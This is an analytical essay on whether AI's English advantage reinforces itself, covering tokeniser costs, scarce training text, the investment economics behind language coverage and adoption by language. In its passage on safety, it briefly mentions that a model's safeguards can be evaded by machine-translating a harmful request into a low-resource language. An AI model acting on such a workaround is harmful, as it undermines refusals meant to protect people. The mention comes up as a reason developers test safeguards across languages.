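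The same definition also produces the later slowdown, which Occhini and colleagues take as a sign that developers had turned from adding languages to refining strong models. Suppose developers add one language a year, starting with the largest, and the languages have 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 million speakers. The number of newly covered speakers halves each year, even though developers add languages at a constant pace. A slowdown in coverage is therefore weak evidence for lock-in unless the number of languages added each year also fell.

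## Does earlier digital infrastructure fix the supply of data?

Model counts can't show whether English's lead reinforces itself, so each link in the supposed cycle has to be tested separately. The first link is the claim that languages with better digital infrastructure end up with more training text. This is broadly true, because developers can't collect text that nobody has put online. It's harder to tell how firmly infrastructure fixes the amount. If developers can make up for a shortage with better methods or data from elsewhere, a language that has had poor infrastructure won't necessarily have poor AI later.

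### From speaker to dataset

Having a phone and a signal doesn't necessarily lead people to write web pages. In Bangladesh, only 9.2% of households own a computer, and a duty on mobile data rose from 3% in 2016 to 23% in 2024, according to figures Roy and Roy compiled. People who share a phone and pay by the megabyte probably write mostly private messages, which web crawlers don't collect.

Writing also has to be stored as characters before a language model can train on it as text. Unicode, the international standard, gives each character a number. If Unicode lacks a script, people who write in it can share pictures of text, but a model can't train on those as text. Even when Unicode includes a script, some fonts don't follow the standard. For years many people in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font that encoded Burmese in its own way, so the same word could be stored as one string in Zawgyi and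 a different one in standard Unicode.

If a keyboard makes a letter hard to type, people leave it out or switch to Latin letters. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that a large share of Indian users type in Latin letters, often mixing Hindi with English. Their Hindi looks nothing like newspaper Hindi, so a model has to learn that the two are the same language.

Unsettled spelling has a similar effect. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of optional vowel marks in Arabic and Hebrew and of South Asian languages written in two scripts. If a word appears 900 times but writers divide it among three spellings, a model may have 300 examples of each instead of 900 of one, and no early sign that the three are the same word.

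Bengali has a long literature but little digital text, and it makes up a tiny share of the web. Printed books could fill some of the gap, but scans are only images until text recognition software turns them into characters. That software has to be trained on pages in the same script that someone has already transcribed correctly.

For many languages, the web has little text beyond a Bible and a Wikipedia edition, and only about 340 languages have a Wikipedia edition. Developers then apply language detectors and quality filters, which can lose much of the text that exists. Detection can be very inaccurate, as with the Gilaki pages described earlier, nearly all of which were in another language. AI developers control detection and filtering, unlike broadband or schooling, so some of the text that seems to be missing exists, but developers failed to find it or threw it away.

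### Text beside speakers

English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank, down from a higher share in the 1990s. Only 5.1% of people speak it as a first language. Misra and colleagues estimate that other major languages, such as Spanish and Russian, each have roughly a tenth as much web data as English. The next table shows the amount of text per speaker in MADLAD-400, the web dataset that Longpre and colleagues used. Speaker numbers are rounded and include second-language speakers. The dataset dates from 2023, so the totals have grown since, but it counts text in the same way for all six languages.

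| Language | Speakers | Tokens | Tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1,900 |
| Russian | 250 million | over 283 billion | over 1,100 |
| French | 310 million | over 283 billion | over 900 |
| Chinese | 1.2 billion | 125 billion | 100 |
| Hindi | 600 million | 7.9 billion | 13 |
| Swahili | at least 80 million | 0.77 billion | 10 at most |

Chinese is an exception, with a low figure despite China's excellent infrastructure. This is probably partly because people there write so much inside apps that web crawlers can't enter.

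Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, would need only 3.2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, to match Swahili's rate of about 10 tokens per speaker, and it has far more than that. But a model learns from the total amount of text, not the amount per speaker, so even perfect infrastructure leaves a very small language short of text. Hindi, by contrast, has plenty of people who could write but not much collected text.

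### How a tokeniser cuts a sentence

Most current tokenisers start from bytes and repeatedly join the adjacent pair that is most common in sample text. A word that is rare in the sample stays split into several tokens, or into single bytes in the worst case.

The table below shows the sentence "The water is cold" split into tokens in English, Yoruba and Amharic. The Yoruba split is only a plausible one, and the Amharic row shows the worst case, in which the tokeniser has learned no Amharic.

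| Language | Sentence | Pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The water is cold | The · water · is · cold | 4 |
| Yoruba | Omi náà tutù | Om · i · n · á · à · t · ut · ù | 8 |
| Amharic | ውሃው ቀዝቃዛ ነው | each byte separately | 29 |

Amharic starts at a disadvantage because UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, takes one byte for an English letter and three for an Amharic character such as ው. A three-word Amharic sentence with nine characters and two spaces takes 29 bytes, which would become 29 tokens in the worst case, where every byte is a separate token. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured a rate close to that with the tokeniser OpenAI uses for GPT-5, at about nine tokens per Amharic word, or 27 for three words.

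Script isn't the whole explanation, because Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet and still needs more tokens than English. It marks tones with accents and some vowels with a dot below, and a letter with both, such as ọ́, takes five bytes. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) compared 120 short programming lessons in six languages. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English, more than Bengali (1.56) or Tamil (2.09). The Yoruba lessons were machine translations with only a light check, so the exact figure is uncertain.

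Token counts also don't show whether a tokeniser splits words at meaningful boundaries. *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream* (Kamali, 2026) gives the example of the Turkish word "evlerden", meaning "from the houses". The split ev · ler · den separates "house", the plural ending and the ending for "from". The split ev · lerd · en produces just as many tokens, but the endings no longer match those in other words. Arimbur and colleagues tested tokenisers on Hindi and Marathi and found that none placed more than 35% of its splits within words at meaningful boundaries.

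### Price, delay and space

Arimbur and colleagues calculated the monthly cost of a hypothetical customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 chats, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. At GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the English chats would cost $200 for input and $400 for output, or about 56,600 rupees in total. The same chats would cost 89,100 rupees in Hindi and 283,600 in Odia, a language of eastern India.

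The choice of model can affect the price more than the choice of language. The same Odia service would cost about 5,100 rupees with a model from the Indian company Sarvam, less than a tenth of the price of the English service on GPT-4o. This comparison doesn't account for answer quality, so the cheaper model may not be an adequate substitute.

The time a model takes to write a reply grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, Amharic needed 6.76 times as many tokens as English. At that ratio, a reply that takes 10 seconds to write in English takes more than a minute in Amharic.

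A model can also read only a limited number of tokens at once. If the limit is 128,000, an Amharic user can fit in about as much content as 19,000 tokens of English. For the Yoruba programming lessons, Roy and colleagues estimate that the effective space is 42% of the usual amount. An AI tutor that needs a long conversation or textbook passages as input would run out of room sooner in these languages.

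Somide's widely varying ratios are hard to compare across languages because they count tokens *per word*, and languages use different numbers of words to say the same thing. Zulu expresses in one word what English expresses in several, so its per-word ratio (2.26) overstates how many extra tokens it needs. Câmara's ratio, which compares tokens for the same content, is 1.62. For Hausa, the per-word ratio (1.35) is lower than the same-content ratio (2.15). The texts differ, but probably not by enough to explain these gaps. Somide's figures are more reliable for comparing tokenisers on one language, because the number of words then stays the same.

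### How far newer tokenisers have helped

The improvement is substantial for large languages. Arimbur and colleagues compared tokenisers on 2,009 professionally translated sentences. The average English sentence took 26 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, so the ratios below mean about 41 tokens for Hindi, 131 for Odia and 358 for Santali, an Indian language with its own script.

| Tokeniser | Hindi | Odia | Santali |
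|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 12.48 | 12.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.81 | 5.58 | 6.44 |
| GPT-4o | 1.57 | 5.01 | 13.72 |
| Sarvam 30B and 105B | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.81 |

Santali actually got slightly worse between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Sarvam's result rules out the idea that its script is simply hard to handle.

Progress outside India is just as uneven. Swahili's ratio in Câmara's legal text fell from 1.98 with GPT-4's tokeniser to 1.42 with GPT-4o's, while Amharic's fell from 9.99 to 6.76. Câmara runs a company that develops language models, so he
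has an interest in criticising the big ones, but the tokenisers and texts are public. In Somide's comparison, Amharic fell from 9.68 with Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.05 with Llama 4, and to 2.47 with Google's Gemma 4. Nearly every tokeniser still split text in N'Ko, a West African script, into almost nine times as many tokens per word as English.

A new model may reuse an older model's tokeniser. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's for GPT-5, and Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash splits ordinary text exactly as V3 did. Developers can't easily replace an existing model's tokeniser, because the model has learned what each token means and would have to learn the new ones. Old choices therefore persist, as the argument for self-reinforcement requires, but only until someone trains a new model with a new vocabulary.

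*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett et al., 2025) found that choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced tokeniser inequality, as did allowing tokens to span spaces, but that enlarging the vocabulary alone did not. The tokeniser in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) has a vocabulary roughly a third the size of GPT-4o's, yet it uses 1.69 tokens per Nepali word, compared with 2.32 for GPT-4o's.

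Specialising has drawbacks, however. Kamali points out that even 4,000 extra tokens for each of 340 languages would add more than a million entries to a shared vocabulary. A separate tokeniser for each language avoids that, but its new tokens have no connection to what the model has learned from other languages, and small languages get much of their help from that learning.

### Too little text or poor design?

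Misra and colleagues write that for languages with little data "there is no workaround" and that the only solution is to build good training datasets. Their study, however, measured how many people use AI, not the effect of training data. In 2025, 9.9% of people used AI in countries whose main language they class as low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. After they adjusted for income, electricity, internet access and age, the gap was 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8).

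This suggests that language holds back adoption, but the study can't show that more text is the only remedy, because it doesn't vary the amount of text or the model design. The classification is also rough, since it counts Angola and Benin as high-resource countries, presumably because of Portuguese and French, although many people there speak African languages at home.

Better evidence for scarcity comes from a study cited by Roy and Roy. In it, XGLM and BLOOM, multilingual models with billions of weights, sometimes predicted text in low-resource languages worse than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token. Both models are old, but their failure shows that including a language in training doesn't make up for a lack of text.

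Somide also compared the languages' token ratios with GPT-4o's accuracy on three African-language tests. Across 15 languages, the two were almost unrelated (correlation 0.04), whereas languages with higher ratios should do worse if bad tokenisers were the main problem. Wolof had a fairly low ratio and averaged only 37.0, while Amharic had by far the highest ratio and averaged 59.3. The flaw in Somide's ratios doesn't seem to explain the weak relation, because Câmara's ratios, which cover nine of the same languages, also have a correlation close to zero with the accuracy scores. Somide attributes the differences in accuracy to the amount of training text. This is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't publish how much Wolof or Amharic text it used.

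Shani and colleagues reviewed research on whether some languages are inherently harder for models. An early comparison of 21 languages had found that models did worse in languages with many forms of each word. The gap shrank considerably when later studies split words at more meaningful places or corrected for how much content each language's data held. Correcting for content matters because a billion bytes holds about a billion characters of English but only about a third as many of Hindi. Two datasets with the same number of bytes can therefore give a model very different amounts to learn from.

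The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Shani and colleagues contrast design with inherent difficulty, not with scarcity. They count how much data a model gets in each language as a design choice. That makes sense for Hindi, where a developer can include more of the available text, but much less sense for Wolof, where a developer may already have used it all. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they rely on may underrepresent languages with very little data.

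Tokenisers have the same limit. Cutting Hindi's ratio from 4.78 to 1.57 lets a developer train on three times as much Hindi content for the same number of tokens, but it doesn't create any new Hindi text. If the developer has already used all the available text, the lower ratio saves computing, and any further benefit has to come from splitting the text in ways that make it easier to learn from. So design probably explains a good deal of the gap for Hindi and Bengali, but much less of it for Wolof.

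"No workaround" still seems too strong, because it doesn't specify how much text is enough. Two of Misra's co-authors later helped build the Chichewa chatbot. Because it started from Google's model, it needed less than a fifth as much real text as MADLAD-400 holds for Swahili.

### Getting data another way

A community can record speech without keyboards, spelling or websites, so it can start without most of the usual infrastructure, but recording is a slow way to produce text. At 150 words a minute, the 107 hours recorded for *Oral to Web* in Bangladesh would come to about a million words, divided among 42 language varieties. Reaching 100 million words in one language would take about 11,000 hours. A voice service can be useful with much less data, because it only has to recognise speech on a few subjects.

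The kind of data matters as well as the amount. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World’s Languages* notes that young men in cities are easier to record than an elderly woman in a village on a bad phone line. Meta claims speech recognition in 1,600 languages, but the article argues that this hasn't made services reliable locally. It also describes Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit that adapted its service using over a million real questions and answers about pregnancy and newborns. Such collections are expensive, and organisations often build them only for their own use, so the next developer may have to start again.

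Digitising archives costs less where the books already exist, and it could help Bengali or Amharic a great deal if text recognition works well in their scripts. It would do little for a language that people have rarely written down. Old books also contain few of the everyday questions people ask a chatbot.

Translation could supply the most text, because there is practically unlimited English to translate. But in the Chichewa project, translation, cleaning and mixing in English together accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement in test scores. A researcher interviewed by Stanford (2025) calls translation a good start that is unlikely to solve the problem. Vietnamese models that relied on translated text often failed because the phrasing was unnatural, even where each word made sense. Translation software also needs existing text in a language to work at all, so synthetic text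 is hardest to make for the languages that need it most. Bad machine output can also pollute the little text that a small language has online.

Moroccan Arabic has little AI support even though Morocco has good internet access and schooling. Kamali, who began training a model for the language in 2023, says developers come to him because their software works in French or English but becomes unusable when someone writes in Moroccan Arabic. Its speakers write online, but they spell words in many ways, and a language detector with no label for Moroccan Arabic may classify their text as standard Arabic. Better broadband would fix neither problem. A detector that recognises the language and a tokeniser that handles its spellings would cost far less than a national network, but someone has to think the language is worth the work of building them.

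## Does investment follow languages that are already well served?

Serving a language makes financial sense for a company if the expected extra revenue exceeds the fixed costs, such as collecting data, writing tests and setting up customer support, which stay the same however many people use the product. Well-served languages can attract more investment because their speakers spend more, which could be true even if nobody had ever built AI in those languages. They can also attract it because the data and tools left by earlier developers make them cheaper to serve. Only this lower cost is clearly feedback from earlier development, so the argument for a self-reinforcing cycle depends on how much of the investment the lower cost explains.

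### What a language would bring in

Take two invented languages, one with many poor speakers and one with a few rich ones.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 80 million | 5 million |
| Share online | 30% | 95% |
| Yearly revenue per speaker online | $2 | $60 |
| Total yearly revenue | $48 million | $285 million |

Language B brings in nearly six times as much money as Language A, with a sixteenth of the speakers. If serving either language costs $60 million a year, a company would serve B but not A, even if neither language had ever had any software.

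But only extra revenue counts. Suppose 80% of B's users also read English well and would pay for the English version. A version in B then adds only $57 million, which no longer covers the cost. Speakers of A who know no other language bring in their full $48 million if there is a version in A, and nothing if there isn't. Companies can therefore neglect a language even when its speakers are rich, if those speakers are bilingual.

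*AI4D -- African Language Program* (2021), which describes an effort to build African-language datasets, reports that the top 100 languages in language technology cover 96% of world GDP but less than 60% of the population. If so, speakers of those languages have at least 16 times the average income of everyone else, though the exact figure depends on how you divide a multilingual country's income among its languages. The other 6,900 or so languages share the remaining 4% of GDP. With world GDP at about $110 trillion, that averages roughly $640 million per language, and a company that captured a thousandth of that would earn $640,000 a year from each language.

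### When earlier work lowers the cost

Suppose a third language, C, would bring in the same $48 million as A but already has open datasets and tests, so serving it costs $30 million instead of $60 million. A company serves C and not A. If its work on C leaves more data and tools behind, the next product in C will be cheaper still. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that people's choices now depend on what others chose earlier as well as on present conditions.

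Languages with small markets often also have few tools. *AI4D -- African Language Program* gives both as reasons for the neglect of African languages. It says that the lack of datasets discourages developers, who would have to start from scratch, and that large companies see little economic interest in the languages.

Earlier work on Twi, a major language of Ghana, may have attracted a larger developer. *NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2021) notes that Google's and Microsoft's translation services had added several African languages but no Ghanaian ones. The paper introduces Ghana NLP, a non-profit that builds open-source language tools. In GRACE's *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre*, Azunre, the group's founder, says that Meta's 200-language translation model, released in 2022, built on Twi data that Ghana NLP had published. He thinks the group's work arguably sparked the big companies' interest.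 That would be path dependence, but the companies started with larger languages such as Twi and Ewe, so market size could also explain their choice.

### Why innovation goes to large markets

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two opposing forces in how profit steers innovation. The price effect encourages innovations that use scarce resources, because what those resources produce is expensive. The market size effect encourages innovations that use abundant resources, because more people can use those innovations. The more easily one resource can replace another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, the stronger the market size effect is relative to the price effect.

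Acemoglu's theory deals with resources such as skilled and unskilled labour, so it applies only loosely to languages. For a Dutch engineer who reads English well, an English chatbot is a close substitute for a Dutch one, and developers can concentrate on English without losing that customer. An English chatbot is no substitute for someone who speaks only Chichewa, so a scarce Chichewa service could command a high price, but only from people who can afford it.

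If one resource can replace another easily enough, an increase in its supply can eventually raise its relative reward. For example, more graduates can lead companies to develop technology for graduates, whose wages then rise relative to other people's. Market size can create feedback in languages too, if better English software leads more people to learn and use English. This feedback would take much longer than reusing a dataset.

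### How strongly medicines follow the market

The effect of market size on innovation is hard to measure because a better product also attracts more customers. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boomers, which drug companies did not cause. As the boomers aged, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for those that middle-aged people take grew.

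In their model, companies compete to make the best drug of each type, and they add research until more of it would lose money. This gives

yearly research spending = yearly profit from having the best drug − (interest rate × average cost of an improvement)

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and an improvement costs $200 million on average. A market worth $48 million a year in profit attracts $28 million of research, and one worth $15 million attracts none. If existing tools halve the cost of an improvement, the $15 million market attracts $5 million. The formula therefore allows for both market size and earlier work, and it shows how a slightly smaller market can get nothing at all.

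To test the effect of market size, Acemoglu and Linn recorded which age groups used each category of drug. They held that pattern fixed, calculated how changes in population and income alone would have altered each market, and compared these potential markets with US drug approvals. A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 4% more new drugs, excluding generics, and 4% to 6% more drugs with a new active ingredient. Actual spending also rose by about 4% for each 1% rise in the potential market, so innovation was roughly proportional to spending.

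Later estimates are lower. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues) found that a 1% larger market brought only about 0.25% more new drugs. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins) found that the scientific research behind drugs did not respond to market size in the decade after Medicare Part D, which extended American public insurance to prescription drugs.

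If the number of products is proportional to revenue, language B gets about six times as many as language A, but with the estimate from Dubois and colleagues it gets only 1.6 times as many. English gains roughly 12,000 models on Hugging Face for every one in the languages that gain the fewest, such as Wolaytta. English has hundreds of times as many speakers as Wolaytta, and they are much richer on average, so its market could well be 12,000 times as large. A proportional response would then explain the gap without any feedback. To explain it with the lower estimate, the English market would have to be about 20 quadrillion times as large, so most of the gap would need another explanation. Neither estimate applies directly to AI models, because a new drug is very expensive to develop and anyone can upload a model.

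AI developers may also time their investments differently from drug companies. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, and Acemoglu and Linn concluded that companies respond to expected changes in the market 10 to 20 years ahead. AI developers can wait, and in the basic version of the drug model, investing early is unprofitable because a rival will have made something better by the time the customers arrive. Forecasts that many more Swahili speakers will come online might therefore attract little investment until those speakers are online.

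### How strongly car makers follow their own past

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, measured path dependence in the car industry. They followed 3,412 patent holders from 1986 to 2005 and counted only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, to leave out trivial ones. Patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles counted as clean, and those for combustion engines as dirty. Each company's stock of past patents lost 20% of its value a year:

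this year's stock = this year's patents + 0.8 × last year's stock

The team also calculated the fuel price each company faced, giving more weight to countries where the company had patented before 1986. The next table shows the percentage change in new patents associated with a 1% rise in each factor, after accounting for lasting differences between companies.

| 1% more of | New clean patents | New dirty patents |
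|---|---|---|
| Own past clean patents | 0.306 | −0.002 |
| Own past dirty patents | 0.139 | 0.557 |
| Other companies' clean patents nearby | 0.268 | −0.093 |
| Other companies' dirty patents nearby | −0.168 | 0.151 |
| Fuel price | 0.970 | −0.565 |

Past work clearly matters. A company with more dirty patents goes on to produce more of them, and the work of others in the countries where its inventors live has the same effect. The evidence on fuel prices is firmer because much of the variation in those prices came from taxes that no car maker controlled, whereas a company's stock of patents reflects its own earlier choices.

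Path dependence this strong doesn't produce a single winner by itself. A company with ten times another's stock of dirty patents would file about 3.6 times as many new ones (10^0.557). If other companies nearby also had ten times the stock, the company would file about 5.1 times as many. Both figures are below ten, so the lead shrinks in relative terms unless something else maintains it. The number of clean patents rose from 10% of the number of dirty patents in the 1980s to 60% by 2005.

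Experience with dirty technology was also associated with more clean patents, though experience with clean technology was associated with even more. Work on one language can similarly help another, as when Google's work on widely spoken languages made the Chichewa chatbot cheaper. Path dependence could still be stronger in languages than in cars, because software is easy to copy. A comparable study would need data on each developer's past work in each language and on changes in demand that the developers didn't cause.

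### Computing by country, spending by language

Much of the money invested in AI goes into data centres, which are easier to count by country than by language. *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (Waters, 2026) summarises a Microsoft report that puts data-centre capacity at 53.7 gigawatts in the United States and 31.9 in China, together about 86% of the world total. Data centres are also used for much besides AI, so their capacity is only a rough measure of computing for AI.

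The same report estimates how far each country's best model was behind the leading one, but this comparison predates the models of late 2026.

| Country | Months behind the leading model |
|---|---|
| United States | 0 |
| China | 5.3 |
| South Korea | 5.9 |
| France | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 |
| Canada | 7.8 |
| Israel | 11.6 |

Investment does not simply follow English, or Britain would be ahead of South Korea and France. China and South Korea fund their own models for strategic as well as commercial reasons, so Chinese and Korean receive investment that a ranking of languages by revenue might not predict. Christian Schlaepfer notes in a CEPA article that many other countries have begun to fund local models to gain more control over AI.

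American spending is an even less reliable measure of spending on English, because American companies train multilingual models and sell them abroad. A data centre in Virginia may, for example, process questions written in Arabic. According to Waters, 26.3% of working-age adults in the United States use AI, compared with 59.4% in the United Arab Emirates and 58.6% in Singapore.

Even with a company's full accounts, dividing the money by language would be difficult, because training a multilingual model is a joint cost, meaning that one payment covers several languages. If you divided the cost by tokens, English would get only 5% of it in the mixture that Longpre and colleagues used for their language experiments. It would get a third in Microsoft's Chichewa project, even though the project was for Chichewa. You could instead estimate how much a company would save by dropping each language,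 but those savings wouldn't add up to the total, because much of the cost would remain whichever language it dropped.

Occhini and colleagues write that languages with existing infrastructure attract "disproportionate investment", but they counted models rather than spending. The Microsoft figures break down computing by country. Neither study measures spending by language, so the evidence that investment follows well-served languages is indirect.

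### Do big releases take money from small developers?

Concentration could also reinforce itself by driving out other developers. Okolo and Tano argued that investors stop funding community projects once a big company claims to cover the languages those projects serve. Occhini and colleagues repeat the claim, citing an audit of web dataset quality, which has little to do with investment, and a policy statement from a G20 advisory group.

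People who work on African languages make this claim most directly. In *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing*, Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru (2023) argue that Meta's exaggerated claims for its 200-language translation model diverted resources from local startups. Hadgu works at Lesan, a translation startup for languages of the Horn of Africa, and Azunre founded Ghana NLP. Both are well placed to know what investors tell small developers, but they also compete with Meta.

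Azunre said in an interview that Ghanaian media outlets asked for as much as $10,000 to cover local projects but reported Meta's release for free. This could harm local projects, because an investor who follows the news would hear about Meta's model but not about a better local one. Yet Azunre also credits big companies with building infrastructure and attracting investment, and Google had given Ghana NLP more than $50,000.

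Hadgu's *Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI* describes a different mechanism, in which a big company's open model becomes the standard, local developers come under pressure to publish their data, and the company uses that data to strengthen its position. If a startup spends $1 million on recordings and a larger rival can use them for free, the startup has less reason to make more. The openness that helped bring Twi into Meta's model could therefore discourage developers from making new datasets. Hadgu's slides include no figures for lost funding.

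*NLP for Ghanaian Languages* reported in 2021, a year before Meta's release, that money for translation into and out of African languages was already scarce, so low funding today doesn't show that Meta caused it. In Lifeboat Foundation's *This company is building AI for African languages*, Hadgu himself blames investors' lack of interest on small markets, weak political support and poor internet infrastructure. Some private money does reach these companies. Lelapa AI, a South African startup, raised $2.5 million from Mozilla Ventures and others, according to *Lelapa Brings AI Talent Back to Africa*.

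Investment in startups of every kind fell worldwide in 2022, so a fair test of the effect of Meta's release would compare startups working on the 55 African languages it included with startups working on languages it left out. Suppose yearly funding fell from $10 million to $6 million for the first group and from $10 million to $8 million for the second. The release would explain about $2 million of the first group's $4 million fall, if funding for the two groups would otherwise have moved together. The test would still be imperfect, since Meta probably chose languages with more data or more speakers.

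### Saturation and falling costs

A company could still find many new customers in English, even if the language already has more models than it needs. In the Microsoft figures, 26.3% of working-age Americans use AI. This weakens the main economic reason to expect investment to spread, which is that a surplus of English models should lead developers to look for customers in other languages.

Even a redundant English language model can be profitable if it takes customers from a rival. Acemoglu and Linn's economic model of the drug industry shows how strong that incentive can be. In their model, a company with a slightly better drug takes the whole market from the previous leader, and its profit depends on how much patients spend, regardless of how good the existing drugs are. Real customers don't all switch at once, so the model probably exaggerates the reward.

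Companies also can't fund everything that would make a profit. If chips and engineers are scarce, they will choose an English project that returns $3 for every dollar spent over a Hindi one that returns $2. Even if English projects became less profitable, companies would not move the money to Hindi until English returned less than Hindi.

Falling costs are a better reason for optimism, because they can make a language worth serving even if its speakers get no richer. At a yearly cost of $60 million, only language B in the first example is profitable. At $10 million, A is profitable as well. At $1 million, so is a language that brings in $5 million, but the average language outside the top 100, which brings in $640,000, still isn't. Developers who can adapt an existing model and machine-translate their tests already avoid much of the cost, but they save less on a language without good translation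 software. Even if costs fall for every language, they can fall most for those on which earlier developers have done the most work.

A company may also profit from supporting a language without selling AI to its speakers. In 2024, TechCentral reported a plan by OpenAI, Meta and the French telecoms company Orange to train models on Wolof and Pulaar, two West African languages with 22 million speakers. Orange wanted models that could communicate with customers across its 18 markets in Africa and the Middle East. A Wolof chatbot could pay for itself by cutting Orange's call-centre costs or keeping customers from leaving, even if nobody in Senegal buys an AI subscription.

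Safety gives developers another reason to work on languages with few customers. CEPA's article points out that people can get around a model's safeguards by machine-translating a harmful request into a language with little data. Someone in London can do this with Burmese, so a company has to test its safeguards in Burmese even if it sells nothing in Myanmar. But a model can learn to refuse those requests without becoming much better at answering ordinary questions in Burmese.

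## Does use of AI in a language improve the next model?

A well-served language could stay ahead without extra investment if the people who use chatbots in it supply data that improves the next model. For that to happen, people have to use AI less in languages where it works badly, and use in a language has to give developers data that improves models in that language. Several studies examine the first condition, although the effect of language is hard to separate from that of income. The second condition is harder to judge because developers publish little about how they train on conversations.

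### Do people use AI less where it works badly?

Models give worse answers to open-ended questions in some languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) generated ten answers to each question in each language and used another model to grade them. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the grader was biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the problem seems to be the content of the Hindi answers.

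Misra and colleagues looked for an effect of language on AI use across 147 countries and economies. People used AI less in countries whose main language is low-resource, but adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age cut the gap from 11.4 points to 2.1. That leaves less than a fifth of the gap for language to explain.

Denmark is a poor comparison for Malawi, so the team's main method gives more weight to countries that resemble the low-resource ones on those measures. Few countries do, so after weighting, the comparison group carries about as much information as 21 equally weighted countries. The team also tried three other methods.

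| Method | Estimated gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting plus a model of AI use | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Weighted regression for percentages (main result) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |

The estimates are all close to 2 points, but two of the intervals barely include zero. The methods share the same data and controls, so they don't independently confirm each other. Literacy isn't among the controls, and people who can't read will rarely use a chatbot in any language.

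Because the team classified each country by a single main language, the Democratic Republic of Congo counts as "high-resource", like Angola and Benin, while Côte d'Ivoire, where French is also the official language, counts as "low-resource". If few people in Congo use AI because they don't know French well, including Congo in the high-resource group makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. That fits the team's report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects.

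If the cycle is self-reinforcing, the gap in AI use between low-resource countries and others should widen over time. From 2024 to 2025, use rose from 8.5% to 9.9% in the low-resource countries and from 17.2% to 21.3% in the others. After adjustment, the gap changed by only 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. One year of data can't rule out either a widening or a narrowing gap.

### Switching to English

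These figures include anyone who used a generative AI product in any language, so someone in Malawi who gives up on Chichewa and writes to ChatGPT in English is still counted as a user. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined which languages people choose, using 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024.

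One study took up to 250 regular users from each of 227 countries and compared the share who mainly wrote in English with the estimated share of the population that knows English. The share of users writing mainly in English was lower than the share of the population that knows it in Europe and the Americas, but higher in Africa, Asia and Oceania, and African languages were almost absent.

Daepp and Slaughter then compared how often people used each language with how well 15 models scored in it on MMLU-ProX, the exam-style test described earlier. Below a score of about 65, most languages were used less than a hundredth as much as English. Above 65, use rose with the score. A score of about 65 looks like a threshold that a model has to reach before people will use it in their own language.

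The sampling could have produced part of this pattern. If half the sample, about 27,000 people, mainly used English, Japanese could hardly reach 1% of English use even if all 250 people sampled in Japan wrote in Japanese. Spanish and French, which also have high scores, could get much higher counts because they are official languages in many countries. Arabic is better evidence for a threshold. It is an official language in more than twenty countries, which could have supplied about 5,000 users, but its use was still below 1% of English use.

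People may also choose English because of the task. Schooling was the main use for most people in two thirds of the countries, and this use was more common in poorer countries. A student in Kenya whose homework is in English has a good reason to ask about it in English, however good the chatbot's Swahili is.

Both results describe 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 70.8 in Swahili on the same test in 2025. If the threshold is real, use of AI in Swahili should have grown since. Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of better models as a natural experiment. For example, if a new model improves much more in Swahili than in French, researchers could check whether use in Swahili also grows more in the following months.

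When people switch to English because a chatbot works badly in their own language, the developer can't see the demand for that language. Suppose 1,000 people would prefer to use a chatbot in Swahili, but it works so badly that 600 switch to English, 300 stop using it and only 100 continue in Swahili. The company would count 100 Swahili users, a tenth of the real demand. But the 600 who switched are already customers, and improving the chatbot's Swahili might please them without bringing in more money. The commercial case for improving it therefore depends mostly on the 300 who left.

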